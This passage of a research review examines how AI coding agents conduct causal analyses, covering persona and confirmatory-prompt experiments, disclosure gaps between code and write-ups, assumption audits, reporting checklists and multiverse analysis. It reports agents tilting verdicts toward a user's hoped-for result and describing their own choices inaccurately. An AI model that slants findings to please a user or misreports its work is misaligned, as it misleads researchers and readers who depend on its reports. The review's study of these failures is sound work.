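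It is also unclear whether the AI reviewer noticed the same flaws as people. It agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70%. But two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of reports at random would also agree about 70% of the time (0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22). The researchers describe the agreement as moderate, using a different measure that allows for the high pass rates. The human reviewers agreed even less with one another on that measure, which suggests that the line between a defensible choice and a serious error was uncertain.

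Bertran and colleagues' auditor did reject more runs under the support-seeking personas. It had the full transcripts, but those personas also called for more aggressive searching, which is easier to spot. No experiment here gave the same reviewers both the summary and the transcript of the same analyses, so none measured how much the transcript helps.

### When the verdict changes more than the estimates

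Alizadeh and colleagues studied the same immigration question with Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, and Codex, running on GPT-5.5. The agents had to write a plan before analysing any data, carry it out as written and avoid tuning the results. Each run ended with a verdict of supported, unsupported or untestable on the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. Each agent completed 20 runs under each of three prompts.

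One prompt was neutral, and another described the agent as believing the hypothesis and favouring tougher immigration laws. This had no detectable effect on the estimates. The average estimate stayed close to −0.008 standard deviations for both agents, and the number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose only from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex.

The paper nevertheless concludes that the belief reorganised the agents' methods. For example, Claude Code included Italy 37.5 percentage points more often, and Codex gave countries and years their own baselines 28.3 percentage points more often. But none of the changes in individual choices was statistically detectable. With 20 runs per prompt and 193 recorded choices, a few shifts of that size could easily occur by chance. The evidence that the belief left the estimates roughly unchanged is stronger than the evidence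 that it changed the methods.

The third prompt, which the paper calls confirmatory, told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. It affected the two agents very differently.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, neutral | Codex, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that supported the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
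| Estimates that were significantly negative | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The share of Claude Code's verdicts that found support rose from 10% to 90%, while the mix of estimates changed too little to rule out chance. Alizadeh and colleagues argue that the bias came from how the agent interpreted its estimates, mainly because it left out its decision rule. A decision rule sets in advance what counts as support, for example a significant negative effect on at least four of six outcomes.

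Omitting the rule from the plan cannot explain most of the change. Only three more plans lacked a rule under the confirmatory prompt than under the neutral one, but 16 more runs supported the hypothesis. Writing a rule down evidently gave no protection against the confirmatory prompt. None of the 11 runs with a rule found support under the neutral prompt, while all eight runs with a rule did under the confirmatory prompt, as did ten of the 12 without one.

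How the agent used its rules probably mattered more. It quoted a rule set in advance in two conclusions, down from ten. In one run, the agent admitted that the answer depended on which summary it used, then chose a loose count of results over the test its main specification called for, which was not significant.

Selective emphasis may also have contributed. The percentages in the table's second row cover every model in a run, not just those the agent emphasised. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run, of which roughly ten were significantly negative. Under the confirmatory prompt, an agent could fit the same 53 models and base its verdict on those ten without changing these percentages. The experiment therefore shows that the verdict can change without a detectable change in the set of estimates, but it does not fully separate slanted wording from selective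 emphasis.

The confirmatory prompt may also have had some effect on Codex. Under that prompt, Codex's share of significantly positive estimates, which count against the hypothesis, fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's specifications, but a search for supporting evidence would produce the same kind of drop. The change was also small enough to be due to chance.

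A user can get a similar result by rerunning a neutral prompt. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in two of 20 neutral runs. At that rate, a user who reran it until it found support would need about ten attempts on average. The final run would contain no record of the earlier ones, and its prompt would look neutral.

### Why the two immigration experiments disagree

Both experiments assigned agents beliefs about immigration and gave them data from the same international survey. The beliefs moved the agents' estimates apart in one experiment but barely changed them in the other. The experiments' designs differed in several ways.

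| | *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Pro-immigration against anti-immigration | Anti-immigration against neutral |
| Statement of belief | A paragraph, with a reminder in every round | Stated once, at the start |
| Order of work | Ten rounds, each after seeing earlier results | Written plan before any analysis |
| Estimate compared | One model chosen from 100 | Average over all models in a run |
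| Main models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |

The studies probably conflict partly because they compared different things. Two groups pushed in opposite directions should end up further apart than one pushed group and a neutral one. The studies also express their estimates in different units, so it is hard to say how large a shift the second should have found if its agents had behaved like those in the first.

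Reporting a single model explains only part of the remaining difference. In the ten-round experiment, the difference had already appeared in the average of all the models fitted in the later rounds, before any agent chose its final model.

The researchers who ran the ten-round experiment repeated it with Codex running on GPT-5.4 and again found a gap, so the effect is not unique to Claude. They also fixed the estimand, requiring every agent to relate the stock of immigrants to a combined welfare score. A gap remained, so belief can matter even when agents can't choose what to measure.

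The most plausible remaining explanation is whether agents settled their plans before or after seeing estimates. In the ten-round experiment, the agents' beliefs made almost no difference in the first round, before they had seen any estimates. Belief also made little difference in the other study, where agents settled their plans before seeing any estimates. If this explanation is right, a stated belief has little influence on what an agent tries first and much more on how it reacts to a disappointing result. Bertran and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their agents could revise their work but did not have to fit 100 models, and belief had only a modest effect. But that study also used different questions and older models.

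Neither team tested this explanation directly. A direct test would require giving the same model the same belief and varying only whether it must commit to a plan before seeing results.

The experiment also didn't test the effect of the reminders. The ten-round prompt told agents to recall their perspective at the start of every round. The persona encouraged them to trust their own judgment about which findings were credible, and stated that different control variables can change the sign of an estimate. A user creates similar conditions by repeatedly restating a hunch and asking for another attempt, but not by mentioning the hunch once. Because every version included the reminders, we can't tell whether the length of the search or the repetition contributed more to the differences between agents.

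### Whether more capable models are harder to steer

The other untested explanation is the difference in models. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are newer than the models in the ten-round experiment and may be better at ignoring an irrelevant belief. Allen and Peterson (2026) found evidence to the contrary in *Intelligence Without Integrity*. They tested 14 models on invented data about prices at 18 hospitals that merged and 32 that did not. The effect of a merger appeared after a delay and differed between subgroups, so the models had realistic choices to make.

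The researchers had built the effect into the data, so they knew the right answer, which nobody knows for the immigration question. They could tell whether a cue about the desired outcome moved a model's conclusion towards or away from the truth. The models most likely to be right under neutral instructions were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most under the cue.

Allen and Peterson give two reasons this might happen. A more capable model can analyse the data in more ways, so it has more to choose from when a prompt favours one answer. Training on human ratings may also teach it to infer what the user hopes to hear. They also give two reasons it might not happen. A model good at separating signal from noise should be good at recognising an irrelevant cue, and training against manipulation might carry over to data analysis.

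Part of the pattern could be arithmetic. A model that is right 90% of the time can lose up to 90 percentage points of accuracy when a cue pushes it towards a wrong answer, while one that is right 20% of the time can lose only 20. Comparing models with similar accuracy under neutral instructions would remove this problem.

Capability alone does not determine whether a prompt changes an agent's conclusion. Claude Code and Codex both ran on leading models of their time, yet the same confirmatory instruction changed 16 of Claude Code's 20 verdicts and only two of Codex's. A user could not have predicted from accuracy benchmark scores which agent would comply.

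## What agents' reports leave out and what they could be required to state

Accuracy scores don't show how a prompt affected an analysis, so readers depend on what the agent discloses in its report. Balaji and colleagues measured this disclosure with ForkSCOPE, a system that compares an analysis's code with its write-up. They applied it to 204 of the red-card analyses that Bertran and colleagues obtained from Claude Sonnet 4.5 under all five personas, and to the analyses of the 19 human teams from the 2018 study that deposited a script.

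### Comparing the code with the write-up

ForkSCOPE uses a language model to split each script into passages that contain a decision, such as dropping players with no skin-tone rating, and passages that don't, such as loading a file. It also splits the write-up into claims and links each decision to any claims that describe it. A decision with no linked claim is a silent decision. About 7–9% of decisions were silent. Analyses contained about 18 decisions on average, so a typical write-up left out one or two.

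The other measure, recall, is the share of decisions found in the code that can be identified from the write-up alone. It was much worse, at about 64% for the agents and 53% for the human teams.

The gap between the two measures probably comes from vague descriptions. Suppose an agent writes "we adjusted for player characteristics" and its code adjusts for position, height and age. A reader with the code can match the sentence to the right lines, so the decision isn't silent, but a reader can't tell from the report alone which variables the agent used. If both measures cover the same decisions, a reader could recover about 64 of every 100 from an agent's report, 7 to 9 would be missing, and nearly 30 would be described too vaguely to reconstruct.

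These results don't suggest that agents disclose less than people do. When a write-up mentioned a decision, it matched the code 92% of the time for agents and 85% for human teams. But 19 teams is a small sample, and the measured share of decisions that write-ups didn't mention roughly doubled when Claude Sonnet replaced Claude Opus as the model reading them. Nobody has established which model is more accurate.

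Both measures also count every decision equally. In the agents' analyses, the verdict was most strongly associated with how the script calculated standard errors, so omitting that choice from a report would matter more than omitting how the script grouped player positions. Neither measure covers work outside the final script, such as models the agent fitted and discarded.

### Gaps that stop others from getting the same numbers

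Another test of a report is whether someone else can reproduce its numbers. Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 coefficients from the published immigration study that the 73 human teams also started from. With the original code, both agents matched every coefficient. Without it, Claude Code exactly matched fewer than 1% on average, whatever other information it had. Codex matched 39% when it had the model specification and the published results, and about 1% when it had only a description of the methods.

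Much of the difficulty came from four choices about the sample that neither the paper nor its supplement mentioned:

- how to treat the value 999,996 in the 1996 income data, which meant that the person had not answered
- whether to count people outside the labour force as self-employed
- how to fit education codes that differed between survey years into three categories
- which country to use as the baseline

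Different readings of these choices changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people per outcome. Working from the methods description alone, Claude Code still got the sign and significance right for 69% of the coefficients, and Codex did so for 78%. People wrote the original paper, so this kind of gap predates AI agents.

Incomplete descriptions of methods are also common. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues gave agents the data and a description of the methods, but not the code or results, for 48 social-science papers whose code other researchers had already verified. The best agent matched the original sign for 91% of the coefficients it produced, and more than 80% fell within the original 95% confidence interval. When a table differed from the original, a language model compared the two scripts to find the cause. It attributed the largest share of the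 differences to papers that had described their code incompletely or incorrectly.

One paper did not explain how the data coded party membership. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrat, while another agent correctly assumed that 200 did. An agent that guesses right leaves no sign that it had to guess, so counts like these miss some of the gaps.

### Auditing the assumptions behind a causal claim

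Comparing code with prose works for choices but not for assumptions, because a script for a difference-in-differences study looks the same whether or not parallel trends holds. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, built a system called ARGUS to check whether papers give evidence for such assumptions. It checks 11 items, including parallel trends, no effect before the policy starts and no interference from other policies. For each item, it searches the paper for relevant passages, and a language model rates the risk as low, medium or high, or "unknown" if the search finds nothing relevant. The tests used invented environmental studies and 26 papers from general economics, none of which evaluated climate policy in the narrow sense.

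About 40% of ARGUS's ratings for the economics papers were "unknown", but that figure doesn't measure how much evidence the papers left out. Two annotators checked five of the papers, and both found relevant evidence for 19 of the 22 items that ARGUS had marked "unknown". ARGUS also rated 25 of the other 33 items too severely. The annotators' own ratings are a better guide to the papers. They judged 46 of the 55 items medium risk, which roughly means partial support, and only seven low risk.

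In 33 altered versions of an invented study, ARGUS caught 89% of the flaws that the researchers had written into the text, but only 45% of those they had created by deleting a section. This is a reason to require a fixed list of fields in a report, since an empty field is easy to spot.

### Whether agents should supply causal knowledge

If agents were allowed to decide less, they would have less to disclose. Zheng and colleagues argue that in causal discovery an agent may inspect data, explain methods and look up background knowledge, but should not supply arrows, directions, priors, constraints or thresholds. A language model learns from text, so an arrow it adds could reflect common belief, the wording of the prompt or an invented mechanism. Once the arrow is in the graph, a reader can't tell whether it came from one of these sources or from evidence in the data.

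They propose five design criteria:

- Separation: the agent's suggestions stay outside the search for the graph.
- Visibility: preprocessing, assumptions and choices of method are explicit.
- Traceability: each part of the graph links back to the data, settings, diagnostics and user decisions behind it.
- Reversibility: users can inspect and undo the steps an agent supported.
- User approval: background knowledge becomes a constraint only if a user accepts it.

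Their platform, causal-learn+, applies these criteria. Its agent might suggest standardising the variables and explain how this could affect the graph, but the change takes effect only if the user accepts it. The platform stores the agent's suggestions, the user's choices, the algorithm's settings and the resulting graphs separately.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the platform with one dataset and don't test whether it helps people draw better conclusions. User approval is probably its weakest safeguard. Someone who doesn't understand faithfulness may accept whatever the agent recommends, and the platform would then record the agent's choice as the user's.

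Other researchers think that keeping a language model's knowledge out of the graph wastes useful information. Data often can't determine an arrow's direction, while the variables' names make it obvious. For example, age can affect income, but income can't affect age. Peng and colleagues designed CauScientist to use such knowledge and to check each proposed change with BIC. On a standard network of eight variables, CauScientist reduced the errors in FCI's graph from 6 to 2.2. However, the language model alone made only 1.4 errors on that network, perhaps because it had seen the published graph in training.

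BIC could also check the directions of arrows in that experiment because the data included interventions. With purely observational data, equivalent graphs get the same BIC score, so it couldn't check the arrows for which the model's knowledge is most useful.

Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, use a more cautious procedure. They ask a language model five times which causal directions the variables' names and descriptions imply or rule out, and keep only those that appear in all five answers. The model can give a direction to a line that the independence tests left in place, but it can't add one. The system then looks for a graph that fits the model's directions and as many of the test results as possible, dropping the least reliable results first.

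To make it harder for the model to recall a published graph, Li and Russo built 54 random graphs and labelled them with real concepts from a database of causal claims. Adding the model's knowledge reduced the average number of errors from 2.0 to 1.2 in graphs with five variables, but only from 7.9 to 7.6 in graphs with 15. These gains may be inflated, because a language model that had seen the true graph wrote the variable descriptions. When the model's directions were poor and the test results were good, adding its knowledge lowered the accuracy score by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

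Zheng and colleagues' objection is about what the graph is evidence of, so better accuracy doesn't answer it. Labelling each arrow with its source would partly answer it, but the labels have to cover indirect influence too. Suppose the data give A — B — C and rule out a collider at B. If a language model supplies A → B, then B → C follows, because C → B would make B a collider. If the report attributes only the first arrow to the model, the second will look like a finding from the data alone, although it depends on the model just as much.

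### A system that must declare its assumptions

Girshovitz and colleagues' system, ARA, counts a causal analysis as valid only if it gives accurate estimates when its assumptions hold, declares those assumptions, and assesses the ones that can be tested with the data. An analysis that gives accurate estimates but doesn't state its assumptions is therefore invalid.

One agent in ARA writes a study protocol and another challenges it for at least two rounds. The system creates one artificial dataset in which the assumptions hold and up to three that each violate one assumption, for example by giving the treated and untreated groups different trends. The analysis code should recover the known effect in the first dataset and detect the violation in the others. ARA allows up to 12 rounds of repairs and then runs the last version on the real data, even if no version passed these tests.

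Girshovitz and colleagues compared ARA with a single script from Claude Opus 4.6 on 33 cases from the benchmark by Sawarni and colleagues. Each case had a precise question and a vague one.

| | ARA, precise | Single script, precise | ARA, vague | Single script, vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence interval | 11 of 33 | 7 of 33 | 13 of 33 | 5 of 33 |
| Interval wholly on the wrong side of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
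| Average cost per run | $12.83 | $0.15 | $11.94 | $0.14 |

ARA's estimates were closer to the reference answers for the precise questions and further away for the vague ones. It sometimes gave no interval because it had recognised that the data lacked something the design needed, such as an instrument or a cut-off, and sometimes because the code had failed. The study doesn't report how many omissions were deliberate, and no expert checked whether the warnings were correct. It therefore shows that a system can be built to raise concerns that a single script would leave unstated, but not how often those concerns are justified.

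### An assumption record for one graph

A declaration is more useful if it also tells the reader what depends on each assumption. Suppose a company gives an agent data on 2,000 past campaigns and asks how advertising, sales and profit affect one another. The data come from the system described earlier in which two effects nearly cancel. The agent runs PC with a 1% threshold and reports advertising → sales ← profit. An assumption record for this graph could look like this:

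| Choice or assumption | Alternative | Chosen by | Can the data test it? | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only these three variables | Add price | User | No | Price might turn out to be a common cause of sales and profit |
| No hidden common causes | Use FCI, which allows them | Agent, by choosing PC | Not in general | Either arrow into sales might reflect a hidden cause |
| No effects cancel or nearly cancel | Allow cancellation | Agent, by choosing PC | No, if the noise is Gaussian | Advertising might affect profit, and sales might cause profit |
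| 1% significance threshold | 5% | Agent | No, but a rerun shows its effect | All three lines remain, with no directions |
| Test for linear relations | Test that also detects curves | Default | Partly | Not known, because the agent did not run it |
| No information about timing | Advertising comes first, then sales, then profit | Default | No, but the user knows the order | Three arrows, all pointing forwards in time |

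The threshold and timing rows show how easily the conclusion that sales don't affect profit could change. The company already knows the order of events. For an effect estimate, the record would also need the estimand, exclusions, adjustment variables and method for calculating standard errors.

Software could fill in much of the "chosen by" column. If a setting appears in the user's prompt, the user chose it. If it appears only in the script, the agent chose it, and if it appears in neither, it is a default. ForkSCOPE keeps a similar log of its own settings, marking each one as decided, defaulted or unknown. The agent has to rerun the analysis to fill in the last column, but each rerun would take seconds for a graph this small.

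### Plans, prompts and logs

An assumption record describes the analysis the agent delivered, but not the ones it tried and abandoned. Registering a plan before anyone sees results lets readers compare the final analysis with the plan. In Alizadeh and colleagues' immigration experiment, Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many models as its plans implied, and the human teams ran 1.8 times as many as theirs implied. Codex ran as many as its plans implied on average, but individual runs ranged from two models to 58. A registered plan is therefore of little use unless the report also lists departures from it.

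Because an agent can finish an analysis in minutes, a user could look at the results, write a plan that leads to them and register it the same afternoon. A data provider could prevent this by releasing the outcome data only after receiving the plan. This is feasible because ARA can write its protocol from a question and a list of variables, and can test its code on artificial data.

Several proposals from 2026 would make researchers disclose how they used an agent. *ACORN* (2026) is a checklist for research with AI coding agents. It covers the model, the context the model received, and where and why the human researcher agreed or disagreed with the agent's decisions. Completed checklists are machine-readable, so researchers can compare practices across many papers.

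*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) sets out levels of scrutiny. At the level it calls "traceable", researchers publish the raw data, a full history of changes to the code, a complete transcript of their prompts and a log of what they did without the AI. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) adds to this list the edits that turned the AI's output into the final text.

Full disclosure isn't always possible, because prompts may contain patient records or trade secrets and companies may not reveal everything their systems do. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for literature reviews with AI tools, allows researchers in such cases to publish anonymised or representative examples, as long as they acknowledge what they could not observe. The same approach would work for causal analysis, although researchers could choose only examples that make their analysis look good.

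### Existing rules that could include these duties

New checklists might not be needed where existing ones already require most of the same information. The TARGET statement, published in 2025, is a reporting checklist for observational studies that try to imitate a randomised trial. Researchers who follow it state the estimand, the identification assumptions and the analysis plan, and report how sensitive the results are to them. An agent's report on such a study could use the checklist with an added column for who made each choice.

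In drug trials, the international guideline ICH E9(R1) requires a precise estimand that specifies the treatment, population, outcome and summary measure, and how the analysis handles events such as patients switching drugs. An agent might otherwise make these decisions in a line of code. For example, deleting patients who switched drugs changes which effect the analysis estimates, even though it looks like data cleaning.

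The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI that produces evidence for decisions about drugs. Under the draft, companies would define what the AI will be used for, assess the risk if it is wrong, plan how to establish its credibility and document any departures from that plan. They would need more evidence when the risk is higher. The same principle would suit agents that run causal analyses, since an analysis used to decide whether a drug reaches patients needs a fuller record than one that helps a manager choose an advertisement.

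Journals could also make disclosure a condition of publication. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) notes that *Nature* and *Science* have guidelines on AI use, but describes rules on scientific method itself as still sparse. If a paper states only that its authors used an AI tool, readers can't tell which threshold the tool chose.

### Boilerplate, overload and false reports

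Disclosure rules can produce empty phrases. An agent can add "we assume no unmeasured confounding" to every report without considering whether the assumption is plausible. A checker that looks only for the right words can miss flaws. In the tests of ARGUS, a keyword program rated 91% of the items in the 26 economics papers as low risk and caught only two of 11 flaws planted in an invented study. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that disclosures should be machine-checkable and scored by outsiders. The last column of the assumption record helps with this, because anyone with the data can check a claim that the graph stays the same at a 5% threshold.

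An agent's full logs would be far too long for a journal referee to use. Kohler and colleagues' agents processed between 2.3 and 5.6 million tokens per paper, depending on the system, although that figure counts text each time an agent rereads it. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) suggests organising records around the links between claims and evidence instead of around prompts or runs. A referee who doubts one number could go straight to the code and data behind it.

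The red-card analyses suggest that a short record can cover many of the important choices. Balaji and colleagues found 317 forks, but only 17 both came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and clearly divided them. Those 17 predicted the agents' verdicts almost as well as a longer list of 36. But neither list explained even a third of the variation in verdicts, so the full log should remain available alongside the short record.

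A more serious objection is that agents may describe their own choices wrongly. In the ForkSCOPE study, about 8% of the agents' descriptions of their decisions did not match the code, though some of these mismatches may be the reader model's mistakes. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tests separately whether a model's code is right and whether its explanation accurately describes its procedure and assumptions. To avoid relying on the agent's account, a program the agent doesn't control could generate the record from the code.

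Readers can't tell from the code why an agent made a choice, and the agent's stated reason may not be the real one. An agent that adds country baselines after seeing an unwelcome estimate can truthfully say that they are standard practice. A log with timestamps would at least show that the agent saw the estimate before adding them. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* proposes building such logging into research tools, which would also spare researchers the work of compiling the logs.

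A user can rerun a neutral prompt until the agent gives the result they prefer, and even a perfect log of that last run won't show the earlier ones. For readers to learn of the reruns, the company that hosts the agent, or the organisation that holds the data, would have to count the runs and report the number.

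## Rerunning an analysis under other defensible choices

A reader who has the data can partly make up for a missing log by running the alternative analyses and checking whether the reported result is typical of them. Multiverse analysis does this systematically by running all the defensible specifications, or a sample of them, and reporting the spread of results.

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalysed a study of 275 women, which had reported that the fertile phase of the menstrual cycle was associated with lower religiosity in single women and higher religiosity in women in relationships (p = 0.012). The original researchers had to decide which days count as fertile, how to predict the next period, who counts as single, and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. took most of their alternatives from the same research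 group's other papers. The options formed 180 combinations, of which 120 were consistent. Only seven of the 120 gave a significant result, and chance alone would produce six on average.

In a follow-up study of 502 women, 42% of the 210 combinations of analysis choices gave a significant result, and the result depended heavily on who counted as single. One answer on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", could apply to women who were single or to women who were not. A clearer question would have cut the number of combinations to 70. Registering an analysis plan in advance would not have helped, because a plan fixes one combination and leaves the results of the others unknown.

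### A grid of twelve specifications

Suppose an agent reports that free school breakfasts raised test scores by 2.5 points. It included all pupils, compared them with pupils at neighbouring schools without free breakfasts, and adjusted for family income. Another analyst might have included only pupils enrolled for the full year, used every other school in the region as the comparison, or adjusted for different variables. Two samples, three adjustment sets and two comparison groups make 12 specifications. The estimates below are invented. Each has a standard error of 1, so those above 1.96 are significantly positive.

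| Adjustment | All pupils, neighbouring schools | All pupils, whole region | Full-year pupils, neighbouring schools | Full-year pupils, whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Family income | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Income and previous score | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Gao and Xiao define three statistics for such a grid. Sign consistency is the share of specifications whose estimate has the reported sign, here 11 of 12, or 92%. The survival rate is the share whose estimate has the reported sign and is significant, here 7 of 12, or 58%. A fork's invalidation rate is the gap between the highest and lowest survival rates among its options. For the adjustment fork, the survival rate is 100% with no adjustment, 75% with income, and 0% with income and previous scores, so the invalidation rate is 100 percentage points. The other two forks each have an invalidation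 rate of 17 points.

The conclusion therefore depends on whether to adjust for previous scores. If the breakfast schools had stronger pupils from the start, the previous score is a confounder and only the bottom row is credible. If the breakfasts began before the previous test, adjusting for that test removes part of their effect and the bottom row is misleading. A reader could decide between these from the date of the first breakfast, but not from the survival rate of 58%.

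### The specification curve and its joint test

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed a closely related method in *Specification Curve* (2015), which a journal later published as *Specification curve analysis* (2020). A specification curve sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks under each one the choices that produced it. Each specification must test the theory in question, be statistically valid and not duplicate another, so taking the logarithm of x + 1 and of x + 1.1 would count as one option.

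One study found more deaths from hurricanes with feminine names, supposedly because people take them less seriously. A reanalysis varied five decisions, which gave 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were in the reported direction, but only 37 were also statistically significant. If names had no effect, chance would produce about 43 such results on average.

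The specifications share the same data and tend to be right or wrong together, so counting significant results is not a proper test. The joint test uses simulation instead. The analyst shuffles the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves the rest of the data intact. The analyst then re-estimates all 1,728 specifications and repeats both steps many times. The real curve counts as evidence of an effect if few of the shuffled curves look as strong, for example in their median estimate or number of significant results. In the breakfast example, if 30 of 1,000 shuffles gave at least seven significantly positive estimates, the joint p-value would be about 0.03. Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to three published findings and judged one robust, one weak and one not robust.

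Shuffling is valid only if any hurricane could have received any name. Schools are different, because richer ones may be more likely to offer breakfasts. Shuffling the breakfasts among schools would break their link with wealth as well as any effect they have on scores. A small joint p-value would then show that breakfasts and scores are associated, but not that breakfasts raise scores. Simonsohn and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which resamples the data, for data without random assignment. Bootstrapping does not remove confounding either.

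### Agents that build and run the grid

Writing out hundreds of specifications by hand is slow, and Gao and Xiao's agentic multiverse analysis hands the work to AI agents. Their experiment with 150 agents had shown that independent runs mostly rediscover the same choices, so they ask a single agent to list the choices directly. A person first confirms which published result the grid will test. The agents then work in this order:

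1. One agent reproduces the paper's main estimates from the authors' data. The run stops if a coefficient is more than 15% off, though in practice the matches were almost exact.
2. Another lists the options a competent researcher would have at each decision, including options it suspects are wrong. It must name the data behind each option, and it found between 138 and 266 options per paper.
3. A third rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid before any alternative estimate exists. It also picks the four to eight decisions that matter most and fixes the method for calculating p-values.
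4. A fourth writes and runs a script for the grid. If a specification can't run, the agent must record the failure and not substitute something similar.
5. A fifth checks the code against the ratings and recomputes three randomly chosen specifications. Serious errors go back for repair before anyone interprets the results.

Two more agents then compare the most consequential choices with what the authors wrote about them, and write the report.

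Rating the options before estimating anything prevents an agent from rejecting an option because of the estimate it produces. But the rating agent has access to the published result, so it could still guess which options would weaken that result. Of 1,857 options in ten papers, the agent rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid.

The code review found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and 41 other major problems. In one case, the real effect had leaked into an agent's placebo test, which looks for an effect where none should exist. The resulting numbers would have looked plausible. Assessing a paper cost between $28 and $96, with a median of $56, and took a median of 3.2 hours of agent time.

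### Ten published papers

Gao and Xiao assessed ten papers from a leading management journal and kept the papers' identities confidential. The grids contain 1,755 estimates in total. Papers D and F each tested two results, and the table covers only the main result for each.

| Paper | Specifications | Sign consistency | Survival rate | Choice or check that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | Definition of the outcome |
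| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | Level of clustering |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | Level of clustering |
| D | 96 | 99% | 78% | Method for p-values |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Already-treated units as comparisons |
| F | 96 | 100% | 67% | Functional form |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | Data cleaning and few clusters |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | Method for p-values |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | Adjustment for an earlier trend |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | Placebo test before treatment |

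Similar survival rates can have different causes. Paper C's median estimate was about 1.2 times the published one, but the paper clustered its standard errors below the level at which treatment varied. When the agents corrected this, the p-value of the paper's own specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.150. The data are compatible with the published effect but too weak to establish it. Paper E has the staggered-treatment problem described earlier. Its estimate came entirely from comparisons with already-treated units, and 78% of the grid's estimates had the opposite sign.

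A high survival rate can also be misleading. Paper J's conclusion survived in 91 of 192 specifications, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment began, so something other than the treatment probably produced both the earlier and later effects. Paper A had a lower survival rate, but all 216 of its estimates were positive. Removing control variables measured after treatment roughly halved the effect.

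Many of the most consequential choices, including the level of clustering, the comparison group and a data-cleaning rule, received little or no discussion in the published papers. Five papers made an explicit claim of robustness that their own data contradicted. One paper stated that clustering at the level of assignment did not change the results, but every headline estimate lost significance when the agents clustered that way. Choices that authors had explained tended to hold up better.

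These figures don't show how often published research is fragile, because Gao and Xiao drew only five of the papers at random. They chose three others while building the system and two because of their subject.

### The m-value

Where Gao and Xiao count the specifications in a designed grid, *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that agents produce when they search freely. Its m-value (short for multiverse value) is

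m(t₀) = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

Here t₀ is the reported result, such as a z-statistic, and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from Π, a distribution of possible analyses. Like a nonstandard error, and unlike a p-value, the m-value concerns other analyses of the same data, not new samples. If the reported analysis were a random draw from Π, its m-value would be below 0.05 only 5% of the time.

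Nobody knows Π, so the researchers approximate it with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs and a neutral one. For the immigration question, equal numbers of agents with each persona then searched for specifications as in the persona experiment and produced about 6,000. The researchers removed those that had unusable estimates or failed an AI review, which left 4,392. To calculate an m-value, they find the share of these results at least as high as the reported one and the share at least as low, then double the smaller share. One human analysis with a z-statistic of −12.2 had an m-value of 0.03, so roughly 66 of the 4,392 results were at least as negative.

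The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 specifications from 42 human teams. Of these, 13.5% were in the most extreme 5% of the reference distribution and 1.8% were in the most extreme 1%. The middle 95% of the agents' estimates spanned 0.040, about 2.8 times the average width of a single analysis's 95% confidence interval (0.014). Generating the reference distribution cost about $100.

The researchers consider the excess of extreme human results consistent with substantial selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that the agents never used, so different methods may explain some of the excess. The 2.8 ratio also depends on how much the question left open, because some of the range comes from the choice between the stock of immigrants and the yearly flow, which are different quantities.

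An m-value also depends on who or what supplies the alternative analyses. Two-thirds of the agents here had a stated belief about immigration, and a different mix of personas could give a different Π. The choice of agent mattered less. When the researchers rebuilt the distribution with Codex, the new and original distributions agreed on whether a human result had an m-value below 0.05 in 93% of cases.

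The agents' estimates were also mostly negative (71%), and the middle 95% of their z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9. A human team that reported a z-statistic of 3 would therefore count as extreme, while one that reported −5 would not.

None of this shows which result is true. Suppose 98 of 100 agents overlook a confounder and find a large effect, while two adjust for it and correctly find no effect. An analyst who also finds no effect would get an m-value of 0.04, because only two of the 100 results are that low. The correct result would therefore look more extreme than the typical wrong one.

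### Testing whether an agent can tell signal from noise

An agent may also give a confident answer when the data contain nothing to find. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, test for this by destroying every relationship in the data they give the agent. For each of 11 public datasets, they asked GPT-5.2-Codex to answer a yes-or-no question with a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

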